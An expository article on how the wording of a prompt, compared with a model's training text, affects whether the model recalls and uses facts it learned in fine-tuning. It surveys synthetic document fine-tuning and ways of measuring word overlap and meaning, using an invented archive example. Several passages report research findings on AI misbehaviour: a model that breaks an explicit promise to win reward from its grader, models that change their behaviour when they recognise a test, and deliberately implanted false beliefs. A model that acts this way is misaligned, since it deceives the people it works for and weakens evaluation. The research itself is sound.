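# Lexical and semantic match between a prompt and what a language model was trained on

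## Facts learned in training and the prompts that bring them out

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from its training text, and developers and researchers can add facts later by training it further. Whether the model states an added fact depends partly on the prompt. It may state the fact in reply to one prompt and miss it in reply to another about the same thing in different words. This can depend on lexical match, the degree to which the prompt shares words and word sequences with the training text, and on semantic match, the degree to which it concerns the same fact, whatever words it uses. Researchers have studied the effects of both with paraphrased questions, with facts that a model learns in one order and is prompted with in the other, and with tasks in which a model has to act on information the prompt doesn't mention.

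### Learning a fact by continuing sentences

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it goes through a passage and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that the token really standing in the passage becomes more probable. For a passage of tokens w₁ to wₙ, training reduces the loss

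L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all positions t, and p is the probability that the model gave to the right token after everything before it. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss. A badly wrong one adds a lot.

Suppose that a training document contains the sentence "The Orrin archive deletes its records after nine days", an invented example used throughout this section. Training raises the probability of "nine" after "The Orrin archive deletes its records after". The training loss has terms only for the exact wording of this sentence and any others that state the fact, with no separate term for the fact itself. If the model later answers a question about how long Orrin keeps things, the change in the weights has carried over from the sentence to the question, which the loss did not guarantee.

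In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns facts at each training step. They took intermediate versions of OLMo, a model whose training data are public, and added passages about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars, to the regular training text. Right after each encounter with a passage, the model gave a higher probability to the correct words. It lost part of this gain over the following steps, when the passage was absent, and learned the fact only as these small gains accumulated. The gain was largest for the exact training sentence, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for statements that combined several sentences of the passage.

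A model can learn a fact and still fail to produce it when the prompt is worded differently from the training text. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a model on invented capitals, always stated as "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed that sentence correctly for 99.5 percent of the facts they tested. It completed none correctly when given the list entry "- Capital of X:", though several rewordings closer to the training sentence still worked. This is an extreme case, because the model had 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and had seen these capitals in only one sentence form.

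A model can therefore remember a sentence without having learned the fact it states. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) use "knowledge" only for information that a model has stored independently of the form in which it appeared in training. They tested for knowledge with biographies of invented people, holding back some sentence templates for each person. For example, a model trained on a sentence saying that someone "is a native of Shanghai" had to predict "Shanghai" in a sentence about that person's birthplace, built from a template it had not seen for that person. They had the model complete sentences rather than answer questions because a model trained only on biographies needs extra training before it can handle questions.

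### Fine-tuning and synthetic documents

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, and it uses vast amounts of general text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, deliberately chosen set of text. It changes the same weights or a small set of added ones, and it may use the same next-token loss. A trained fact is a statement that the model learned from documents in either stage and that the prompt does not state. Its training text is all the documents that express it, in any wording.

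Fine-tuning a model to add facts can damage those it already stores. When Zucchet and colleagues went on to train their models on new people, the models' stored facts about the earlier ones quickly deteriorated. Repeating a single sentence many times is also a poor imitation of pretraining, where the same fact appears in news reports, manuals and debates. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is meant to reproduce that variety by training the model on many generated documents written as if a chosen fact were true.

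*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. The researchers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It then proposes ideas for documents of each kind, writes them, and criticises and revises the drafts. The researchers put a short marker in front of each of the 40,000 synthetic documents, mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, and fine-tune on the mixture. Without the markers and web pages, the finished model tends to mention the fact in reply to unrelated questions. For Orrin, the synthetic documents might include a page from the archive's handbook, a comparison of storage services and a forum post by a customer who came back on day ten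 to find the files gone.

The chosen fact is often false, which is convenient for research because an answer that follows it is very unlikely to have come from pretraining. One example is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the real figure is about 350 °F. Anthropic also uses SDF as part of training its commercial model Claude, with documents in line with the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave.

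### A trained fact and a fact in the prompt

Suppose the model fine-tuned on the Orrin sentence works as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. A ticket asks it to choose how often to back up a project's files, and mentions in passing that they go to the Orrin archive. The ticket doesn't mention that Orrin deletes records after nine days. Backups therefore have to run less than nine days apart to copy every record before Orrin deletes it. The mention of the archive is the cue, the part of the prompt that relates to the trained fact without stating it.

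The task would be much easier if somebody had pasted the sentence about nine days into the ticket, because the model could then work from the words in its prompt instead of having to recall the fact from its weights with only a cue. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, measured this difference using facts in a made-up vocabulary. A model might learn that "gruds" are "abmes" and that "abmes" are "rony", and then have to judge whether "gruds" are "rony". Overall, a model with the documents in its prompt drew such conclusions better than the same model fine-tuned on them, though the size of the advantage varied a good deal between tests. *New News* (2025) reports a substantial gap of the same kind for questions about the implications of invented news items. The gap also depends on the fine-tuning text.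 When Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the documents in its prompt and added these to the fine-tuning text, fine-tuning in many cases did better than putting the documents in the prompt.

Putting a fact in the prompt works well, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give two reasons to train it in instead. A model that reads an implausible claim in its prompt is likely to disbelieve it, and a capable model may recognise the claim as part of a test and change its behaviour. A model may also attribute the fact to the prompt. An agent that calls nine days "the figure given in the ticket" is behaving differently from one that simply knows about Orrin. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in a labelled block at the start of the prompt.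 When the unmodified model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the block as its source. On simple questions, it acted on the fact without naming the source only 9 percent of the time.

Researchers call the second kind of behaviour out-of-context reasoning. The model reaches an answer or chooses an action by drawing on facts from training that are absent from its context, meaning the text in front of it. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition, with the example of a model that is asked how the AI of a fictitious company called Latent would reply to a question about the weather, and replies in German. The prompt might contain an instruction to use German, or the model might be reproducing a memorised training example that matches the prompt exactly. The model might also have read in one document that Latent makes a chatbot called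 Pangolin, and in another that Pangolin answers in German, and combined the two facts. Only this last case is out-of-context reasoning, although the reply is the same in all three.

Definitions of out-of-context reasoning differ on whether the model may write out its reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, applies the term when the reasoning steps are missing from the context, as when a model names, with no intermediate text, the winner of the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born. By that standard, an agent that wrote "Orrin deletes after nine days, so weekly" before choosing would be reasoning at least partly in context. The broader definition depends on where the fact came from, so the agent may write any number of notes as long as it learned the nine-day figure in training.

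### Completing, answering and using

A model can do three rather different things with the Orrin sentence, and experiments on trained facts do not all measure the same one.

| What the model does | Prompt | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the training sentence | "The Orrin archive deletes its records after" | "nine days" |
| Answers a direct question | "How long does the Orrin archive keep its records?" | "Nine days" |
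| Uses the fact unasked | A ticket that mentions the archive and asks for a backup interval | An interval under nine days |

A language model that can complete a text it was trained on may still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, one biography each. The models learned to predict the first token of each personal detail in the biographies with over 99 percent accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach them what a question was. When tested on the other half, the models answered 9.7 percent of the questions correctly.

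Large commercial models, which are trained on far more varied text, show a milder form of the same gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) took facts from Wikipedia and gave models the original passage up to the point where each fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98 percent of the facts this way. When asked without the passage and without room to reason first, they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts. To count as recalling a fact, a model had to answer all four questions about it correctly. Two of the four reversed the order of the original statement, so some of the shortfall comes from the reversal and not from new wording.

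Using a fact requires more than stating it when asked. In the backup task, nobody asks about deletion, so the agent has to take the nine days into account while deciding something else. It may fail to do so even if it could answer a direct question about them. Berglund and colleagues saw this difference in their chatbot experiments. With enough training data, even the smallest models they tried could recall the description of what a chatbot does, but acting on the description, by replying in German, improved much less in small models than in large ones. These were GPT-3-generation models, and acting on the description also required the ability to reply in German, which recall did not.

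Work on SDF now tests separately whether models use the facts they were taught. Slocum and colleagues asked their cake-trained model to write code for a smart oven, build a web page with a baking recipe, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Their models generally applied the implanted facts in such tasks, except for facts that flatly contradicted basic knowledge. But in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, staff of Apollo Research describe models that answered direct questions about the fact well and then worked through an evaluation task as if they had never learned it. They attribute this to salience, meaning how readily the fact comes up. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* similarly reports that documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted a model's sentiment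 on directly related questions but left its behaviour on downstream tasks unchanged. However, a general sentiment is vaguer than a nine-day limit, so it is harder to say what acting on it would look like.

When a fact learned in training does affect a model's behaviour, the effect can be large. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of an OpenAI model, each on a different set of documents. One set described the automated grader that scores the model in training as rewarding task completion, and the other described it as rewarding honesty. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The copy trained on the task-completion documents broke the promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other copy.

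The Orrin task also needs a comparison of this kind. Many agents would back up a project every day without having read about Orrin, so a short backup interval alone is weak evidence that an agent used the fact. Better evidence is a difference between the agent's choices and those of a copy that never saw the Orrin documents, or that learned "ninety days" instead of "nine".

Suppose the comparison is favourable, and the agent reliably chooses a shorter interval than the untrained copy does when the ticket mentions "the Orrin archive and its records". Somebody then rewrites the ticket so that the project's files go to "Orrin's storage for old files". The task and the archive are the same, and the nine days matter just as much, but only the name is left from the training sentence's wording. If the agent now ignores the fact, the new phrase may have made it less likely to recall the nine days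 while working on backups. Or the new phrase may have kept it from recalling them at all, even if someone asked outright how long Orrin's storage keeps old files.

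## Same words or same meaning: two kinds of match and how to measure them

The ticket's two phrases, "the Orrin archive and its records" and "Orrin's storage for old files", refer to the same fact, but one repeats much more of the training sentence than the other. To attribute a change in behaviour to the wording, an experimenter has to show that the lexical match fell and the semantic match did not. Counting shared words is mostly enough to measure the lexical match, but assessing the semantic match takes judgement, and the automatic methods used in place of judgement also have faults.

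### Counting shared words

The usual units for comparing wordings are n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. "Archive" is a 1-gram, and "Orrin archive" is a 2-gram, or bigram. The overlap between a cue c and a training document d is the share of the cue's n-grams that also occur in the document:

overlapₙ(c, d) = (n-grams of c that occur in d) / (all n-grams of c)

If the sentence "The Orrin archive deletes its records after nine days" is the whole document, four questions give these results:

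| Cue | Shared words | Shared bigrams | Asks about the trained fact? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When does the Orrin archive delete its records?" | 5 of 8 | 3 of 7 | Yes | After nine days |
| "How long are old files kept in Orrin's storage?" | 1 of 9 | 0 of 8 | Yes | Nine days |
| "Which archive deletes its records after nine days?" | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | Yes | Orrin |
| "Does the Orrin archive need its records after nine days?" | 8 of 10 | 6 of 9 | No | Yes or no |

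The counts ignore capitals and punctuation, and treat "Orrin's" as "Orrin". They count "delete" and "deletes" as different words. A rule that merged the two would raise the "When" question's score to 6 of 8 words. In cues this short, one word changes the score by a tenth or more, so the experimenter should choose these rules before looking at any results.

Word overlap matters even when the fact is in the prompt. *NOLIMA* (2025) tests whether models can find information in a long prompt. It minimises the literal overlap between each question and the passage that answers it, because shared words might make the passage easier to find.

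A common alternative is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses it to compare test prompts with training prompts. Jaccard similarity suits texts of similar length. The "When" question scores 5/12, or about 42 percent, against the Orrin sentence, but it could score no more than 2 percent against a handbook page with 400 distinct words, even if the page contained the question word for word.

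Dividing by the cue's own length avoids that problem but favors long documents, which are likely to contain "how", "long", "are" and "in" whatever their subject. Using longer n-grams helps, and so does splitting documents into passages. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) splits the subtitles of its training videos into 2,564 overlapping passages of 220 tokens. For each of 110 test questions, it reports the highest similarity to any passage and the highest similarity to any of 174 training questions.

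### Searching the whole training text

Taking the highest value is the right choice for trained facts too. If T is the training text, the lexical match of a cue is

Lₙ(c) = max overlapₙ(c, d), over all documents d in T

Among tens of thousands of synthetic documents, a cue that paraphrases one sentence may repeat the wording of another. Suppose a customer's forum post contains the sentence "Old files are kept in Orrin's storage for nine days." The "How long" question shares 7 of its 9 words with that post. An experimenter who compared the question only with the handbook's sentence would record a match of 1 in 9, and might take a correct answer as proof that the model can handle new wording. An average over all documents would hide the problem, since one post among 40,000 barely changes the average.

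The maximum is the same whether one document repeats the cue's wording or five thousand do. Models learn facts through repeated small gains, so the number of close matches probably matters too, and an experimenter can report it alongside the maximum.

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) pools the documents instead. Its coverage statistic, intended for songs and books, is the share of a text's words that lie inside a run of at least five words found anywhere in a corpus. Shorter runs too often match by coincidence. Against the Orrin sentence alone, ignoring punctuation, coverage is 7 of 8 words for the "Which archive" question, 5 of 10 for the "need" question, and zero for the other two. Coverage therefore can't distinguish a cue that repeats "the Orrin archive" from one that repeats only the name. The maximum is more informative for cues of eight or ten words.

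You can't tell from a low match on either measure whether the content was in training. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) included heavily rephrased test questions in a model's fine-tuning data. A search for any shared run of eight words flagged less than 1 percent of them, but training on them significantly raised the model's test scores.

### Judging whether the fact is the same

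Semantic match is awkward to define for cues because a cue is often a question, while the trained fact is a statement. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) note in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* that the field uses two definitions of equivalence. Two statements are equivalent if each follows from the other, and two questions are equivalent if they have the same answer. Neither definition covers a question paired with a statement.

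A single fact answers both the "When" and "Which archive" questions, but their answers differ ("nine days" and "Orrin"), and plenty of unrelated questions also have the answer "nine days". Comparing answers is therefore also the wrong test here. A better method is to fill in the correct answer and compare the resulting statement with the trained fact. The "When" and "Which archive" questions both become the training sentence. The "need" question becomes a claim about what the archive needs, which the training sentence doesn't settle.

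Some cues cover more than the trained fact, such as "When and how does the Orrin archive delete its records?" *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (2019) defines a looser relation that fits these cues, in which question A entails question B if every answer to B is at least a partial answer to A. By that definition, the longer question entails the "When" question. A model that replied "after nine days" would have produced the trained fact without explaining how the records are deleted.

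People can make most of these comparisons reliably. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five annotators judged whether two questions could be swapped without changing the answer, and they agreed with an automatic check in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. People are less reliable on borderline pairs. In *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a semanticist and a student judged whether sentence pairs were paraphrases. An older dataset had scored these pairs 4 to 5 out of 5 for similarity, but the two annotators sometimes agreed that a pair scored 5 was not a paraphrase, or that a lower-scored pair was.

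The mutual entailment rule counts two texts as having the same meaning if each implies the other. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used a classifier to apply this rule to a language model's answers. They gave it each answer together with its question, because "Paris." on its own implies nothing about France. The classifier's output matched hand labels in 92.7 percent of cases in one dataset and 95.5 percent in another.

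Requiring entailment in both directions is stricter than most people's idea of a paraphrase. In the corpus of *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators found entailment in both directions for only 64 percent of the pairs they had called paraphrases. They found it in only one direction for 28 percent and in neither direction for 8 percent. The "How long" question could fall into the one-way group, because "old files" might be narrower than "records".

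Automatic entailment classifiers can misjudge texts that have the same meaning but differ greatly in length. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested such classifiers on pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity was 0.29 on a scale where 1 means equivalence. The same error could occur when a short cue is compared with a wordy training document.

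The third measure, and the most convenient, is embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and the cosine of two embeddings is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. Shared words raise the cosine regardless of what the texts mean. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the original and the contradicting version had an average cosine of 0.91. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a working safety check meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction drifted from the original. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", in an instruction about patients with chest tightness, left the cosine at 0.96. The alarm was set to go off below 0.60, and none of 56 changes that broke the meaning triggered it.

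Word order also matters. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, found that models often represent "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" as closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". Both alternatives share five of their six words with the original, but only the Portsmouth prompt keeps them in the same positions.

Training an embedding model to judge similarity only partly helps. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shared its words. Embedding models almost always placed the paraphrase closer to the original sentence when the distractor only named a different entity. They did much worse when the distractor changed an attribute or a relation, such as saying that an archive copies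 its records instead of deleting them.

An experimenter who measures semantic match with cosine is therefore partly measuring lexical match again. Cosine can still serve as a rough filter among cues with equal word overlap, where the two best of the nine embedding setups Frias tried distinguished paraphrases from reversals fairly well. For an experiment with a few hundred cues, though, it is affordable to have people read the filled-in statements, and they make fewer systematic errors.

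### Same words, different meaning, and the matter of direction

The Orrin questions show that one kind of match can occur without the other. In the "need" question, 80 percent of the words appear in the training sentence, but the question asks about something else, while the "How long" question shares only 11 percent of its words with that sentence and asks for the trained fact.

The same is true of real sentences. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) collected 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, some with the same meaning and some without. They made the pairs by swapping words within sentences from Wikipedia and the question site Quora, and by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" contain the same words but differ in meaning, as do "flights from New York to Florida"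 and "flights from Florida to New York". "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" keeps its meaning when the date moves to the front.

Such pairs were rare in earlier data, and models trained without them classified sentences with shared words as having the same meaning. BERT, a leading model at the time, classified 33.5 percent of the Quora-based pairs correctly after training on ordinary Quora questions. Adding about 12,000 of the new pairs to its training data raised its accuracy to 85 percent. A high error rate on word-swapped pairs may therefore reflect training that didn't require the model to tell them apart, rather than an inability to do so.

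Direction, meaning which part of the fact the prompt supplies and which part the model has to produce, is a third variable, separate from both kinds of match. The training sentence gives the archive first and the nine days afterwards. The "When" question follows that order, and the "Which archive" question reverses it. The reversed question has the higher lexical match (7 of 8 words, against 5 of 8), but models trained on a fact in one order often fail when prompted in the other. Comparing the two questions could therefore suggest that sharing more words makes recall worse.

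None of the measures of meaning would detect a change of direction. Kuhn and colleagues' rule correctly counts "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" as equivalent, because direction isn't part of the meaning. A change of word order doesn't always change the direction. For example, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" rearranges "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", but both supply Pittsburgh and leave the model to name the other city. The experimenter therefore has to record direction separately for every cue.

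### Names, translations and formats

Some cues are hard to place on either scale, most clearly a proper name that stays the same when every other word changes. The formula gives "Orrin" no more weight in the "How long" question's score than it would give "in" if that word matched. But without the name, the question becomes "How long are old files kept in storage?", which no longer concerns the trained fact. The lexical match drops only from 1 of 9 words to 0 of 8, while the semantic match falls sharply.

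*Sentence Smith* (2025), a method for generating test sentences, treats replacing a word with a more general one as a change that breaks a paraphrase. In the Orrin question, however, replacing "archive" with "storage" is harmless because the name still identifies the right archive. It therefore makes sense to record separately whether a name is kept, replaced or absent.

A question can replace a name with an alias. Suppose people also call the Orrin archive "the Harrow Street depot". A question about how long the depot keeps old files still concerns the same fact, so its semantic match is high. But to answer it, the model must also have learned that the two names refer to one archive. If the model fails, the experimenter can't attribute the failure to the wording until a separate question shows that the model has learned the alias.

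A translation keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes nearly all the words. "Nach wie vielen Tagen löscht Orrin seine Akten?" asks in German after how many days Orrin deletes its files, and shares only one of its eight words with the training sentence. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that n-gram checks and searches with standard embeddings missed translated test questions, and that only embedding models trained on several languages could detect them. Models trained on the translations still scored far higher on the original tests. Models can evidently use content learned in one language to answer questions in another, even when few words are shared, at least when they have seen whole test questions with their answers.

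A change of register rewords the cue for another social setting. An irritated customer might ask the "How long" question as "How long till Orrin bins my stuff?", which also keeps only the name. Human judgments of such paraphrases can be unreliable. The annotators for *Say It Another Way* (2025) agreed poorly on paraphrases that substituted synonyms or switched to African American English, a dialect in which none of them had formal expertise. They disagreed mostly about whether a sentence sounded natural. An experimenter should ask separately whether a cue sounds natural and whether it concerns the same fact, so that judges don't mistake clumsy wording for a different meaning.

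Document format causes the opposite problem to translation, because the words can stay the same while the text around them changes. Jang, Kim and Lee's model failed on the list entry "- Capital of X:", although all its words appear in the same order in the training sentence "The capital of X is Y". The overlap is 3 of 3 words and 2 of 2 bigrams, a perfect lexical match by the formula. The list entry differs in its dash, colon and capital letter, and it lacks "The" and "is". We could count punctuation as words in the formula, but it is easier to treat layout like direction, as something to hold fixed or vary on purpose.

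### Crossing the two kinds of match

Writing test cues in the obvious way confounds wording with meaning. A writer changes a word or two of the original to make a cue with a different meaning, but rephrases the whole sentence to make one with the same meaning. The "need" and "How long" questions were written this way. In the sentence pairs Frias studied, natural reversals had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for faithful rewrites.

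Frias tested nine embedding setups on two tasks using such pairs, and in 13 of the 18 combinations every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful rewrite did. When word overlap was balanced across the two groups, the same setups ranged from slightly worse than chance to fairly good. Each task had only ten pairs of each kind, so the individual figures are rough, but the change in results is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

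The remedy is to cross the two variables. Dumpala and colleagues likewise call for all four combinations of similar or dissimilar words with equivalent or different meaning. Zhang and colleagues' pairs cover only the half with high overlap. For Orrin, a minimum design looks like this:

| | Trained fact | Different fact |
|---|---|---|
| High lexical match | "When does the Orrin archive delete its records?" (5 of 8) | "When does the Orrin archive copy its records?" (5 of 8) |
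| Low lexical match | "How long are old files kept in Orrin's storage?" (1 of 9) | "How long are new clerks trained in Orrin's offices?" (1 of 9) |

Each row has equal overlap. Every question gives the name and asks for a time, so the direction is fixed. In a real experiment, each count would be the maximum over the whole training text, and each cell would need many facts, with several wordings of each.

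Comparing the two cues in the left column measures the effect of wording. The right column tests whether the model has tied "nine days" to the words around it. If the model also gives "nine days" as the time after which Orrin copies its records, its correct answer about deletion is poor evidence that it learned the fact.

Rizwan and colleagues give a reason to expect such errors. They used AlphaEdit, which changes a stored fact by directly altering a model's weights, then tested prompts about other facts that should not have changed. The model's top answer changed for 56.6 percent of prompts worded like the edited one and for 49.3 percent of prompts worded differently. The gap is modest, and editing is not fine-tuning. However, they recommend that tests of fine-tuning also include control prompts that use similar wording but ask a different question.

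The same design works for the backup ticket if the experimenter counts overlap for the cue alone, since the rest of the ticket is about backups and would dilute every score equally. "The Orrin archive and its records" shares 5 of 6 words with the training sentence, and "Orrin's storage for old files" shares 1 of 5. Replacing Orrin with Halden, an archive the model has no training on, gives controls that share 4 of 6 and 0 of 5. An agent that uses the trained fact should choose shorter backup intervals for Orrin than for Halden. If it does so only with the first wording, the rewording has stopped it from using the fact.

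## Reworded prompts after training on one wording or on many

An experimenter can test how wording affects the use of a trained fact by changing either the training documents or the question. Varying the Orrin documents while keeping the question the same shows how to teach a fact so that more prompts bring it out. To measure how much less often the model uses the fact after a particular rewording, the experimenter varies the question and leaves the documents alone. Most published experiments vary the documents, so they give only indirect evidence about what happens when somebody rewrites the backup ticket.

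### Three hundred copies or three hundred paraphrases

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and described each in one sentence. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with that country's calling code. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 copies of each sentence. A test prompt then named a chatbot and gave it an input, and the model had to respond as that chatbot would.

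Across 100 inputs per chatbot, the fine-tuned model succeeded at most 6 percent of the time. The same model without fine-tuning succeeded 2 percent of the time, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading. The fine-tuned model scored higher after one pass over the same copies than after five.

They then had ChatGPT write 300 versions of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none contained an example of the task. Accuracy rose to 17 percent. In another set of runs, they kept the amount of training data constant, varied the share of paraphrases, and added worked examples for three other chatbots. Accuracy stayed near zero with copies alone, despite the worked examples, but was already clearly above the untrained model's when paraphrases made up a tenth of the data.

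All these runs used the same test prompt wording. They show that varied training text helps, but not why, because 300 paraphrases differ from 300 copies in several ways. A large set of paraphrases is more likely to include a sentence that resembles the test prompt, which raises the maximum lexical match. Some paraphrases also reverse the order, putting the language before the name, as in "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and order has a strong effect of its own. The varied wording may also have led the model to store the fact differently.

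### Where the model stores the fact

Allen-Zhu and Li separated some of these explanations with their invented biographies. Each biography has six sentences, which give the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order. The models that could answer so few questions had seen one biography per person. Further models saw five:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
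|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Shuffling introduces no new sentences, so a question shares about as many words with the shuffled biographies as with the original. Accuracy still rose about sevenfold, so a closer lexical match can't be the whole reason that variety helps. Giving each person a single biography in a random order didn't help (4.4 percent accuracy); the model had to see the same person's details in several orders.

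To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li ran biographies through the trained models and recorded the internal state just before each detail. They then trained a simple classifier to predict all six details from each state. In models trained on one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer almost perfectly from the state just before the employer's name, but from earlier states it was right about 2 percent of the time, little better than guessing. In models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, it predicted all six details almost perfectly from the state just before the first detail.

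The models trained on one biography per person had evidently tied the employer to all the text before it. They could predict the company after the birth date, city and university, but not from the name alone, and a question supplies only the name and the kind of detail wanted. The result for birth dates fits this explanation, because the birth date came straight after the name in every biography, and the same models answered 33 percent of questions about it correctly. In a second test, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models only a person's name and tried to read the details from the resulting internal state. Accuracy on this test closely tracked accuracy on the questions.

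The same could happen with Orrin. If every document gave the archive's founding year, then its address and then the nine days, a model could learn to predict "nine" from the preceding text without connecting it to the name. The model would then fail to answer a question about Orrin, even one that repeated most of the training sentence.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, found a related pattern in three existing models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 10,000 invented biographies and then on questions about half of the people. They fine-tuned another copy on the biographies and questions mixed together. Both copies stored the biographies and learned the training questions, but the copy with mixed training scored over 38 points higher on questions about the other half of the people.

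Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues then compared a model's internal state just before a detail in the biography with its state after a question about that detail. The model usually answered correctly when the two states were similar enough. For one of the six details, they were that similar in 76 percent of cases after mixed training and in 20 percent after training in two stages. Mixed training had also made the model rely on the words for the person and the kind of detail when it stored a fact, and those words also appear in a question. The model trained in two stages relied on the full preceding text.

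On this account, a new wording succeeds if it puts the model in roughly the state from which it learned to produce the answer. Sharing words with the training prompts is one way to do this, but training on varied wordings can also make different wordings produce the same state.

Neither study measured the effect of rewording the questions. Allen-Zhu and Li used one question form for each detail, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and taught the models that form with questions about other people. Their 96.6 percent accuracy is therefore for question forms the models had already seen, and it might have been lower with a different form.

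### The wording of other facts

Rewording some facts in the training data can also help a model with other facts it has seen in only one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on 100,000 people with one biography each, then added another 100,000 people with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the added people only. Accuracy for the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their biographies had not changed. With more realistic biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10 to 76.3 percent. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra material seems to have to resemble the biographies in form.

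*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) removes natural wording from the first stage of training. A model first memorises 100 facts for each of five relations through a key token. It then trains on some of these facts with ordinary prompts and is tested on all of them with new prompts. Accuracy was 0.55 when the second stage used one prompt and above 0.9 when it used ten. The model had memorised the facts before the second stage, so the extra prompts must have helped it retrieve them.

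The wording of facts taught later can also impair a model's recall of earlier ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught versions of the Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another. They taught each fact using either a single statement in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts when trained on the single statements and 46 percent when trained on the varied examples.

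A follow-up experiment separately varied the wording of one fact and of the ten facts that came after it. The model answered 8 to 9 percent of questions about the original fact when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48 percent when they came as varied examples. The wording of the original fact made no clear difference to how well the model remembered it. O'Neill and colleagues caution that repeating one sentence changes the weights more than training on varied examples does, which may account for part of the forgetting.

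A question's lexical match with the documents about a fact is therefore a limited guide to whether the model will answer it. Two models could learn about Orrin from identical documents, so every question would have the same lexical match for both. One might still answer far more questions because it had seen other archives described in many ways, or because its later training was less repetitive. An experimenter has to consider such differences in training when comparing wordings across two models, but can avoid the problem by comparing two prompts on the same model.

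### Articles and questions as training text

*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) varied the format of both the training text and the test in nearly 4,000 experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 models. After fine-tuning on 259 Wikipedia articles about events more recent than its original training data, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 11 percent of exam-style questions about those events.

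For the main experiments, they wrote facts about real and invented people, animals and companies. They presented the facts as question-answer pairs, Wikipedia-style articles, or steps in worked reasoning problems, among other formats, with about 10,000 characters of training text per fact. The tests included direct questions, articles with gaps to fill in, and reasoning problems where the fact was useful. They kept only test items that the model answered correctly five times out of five when the information was in its prompt.

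Accuracy tended to be highest when the test had the same format as the training text. For example, models trained on reasoning problems did best on reasoning problems and worse on direct questions. One would expect this if a prompt's resemblance to the training text improves accuracy.

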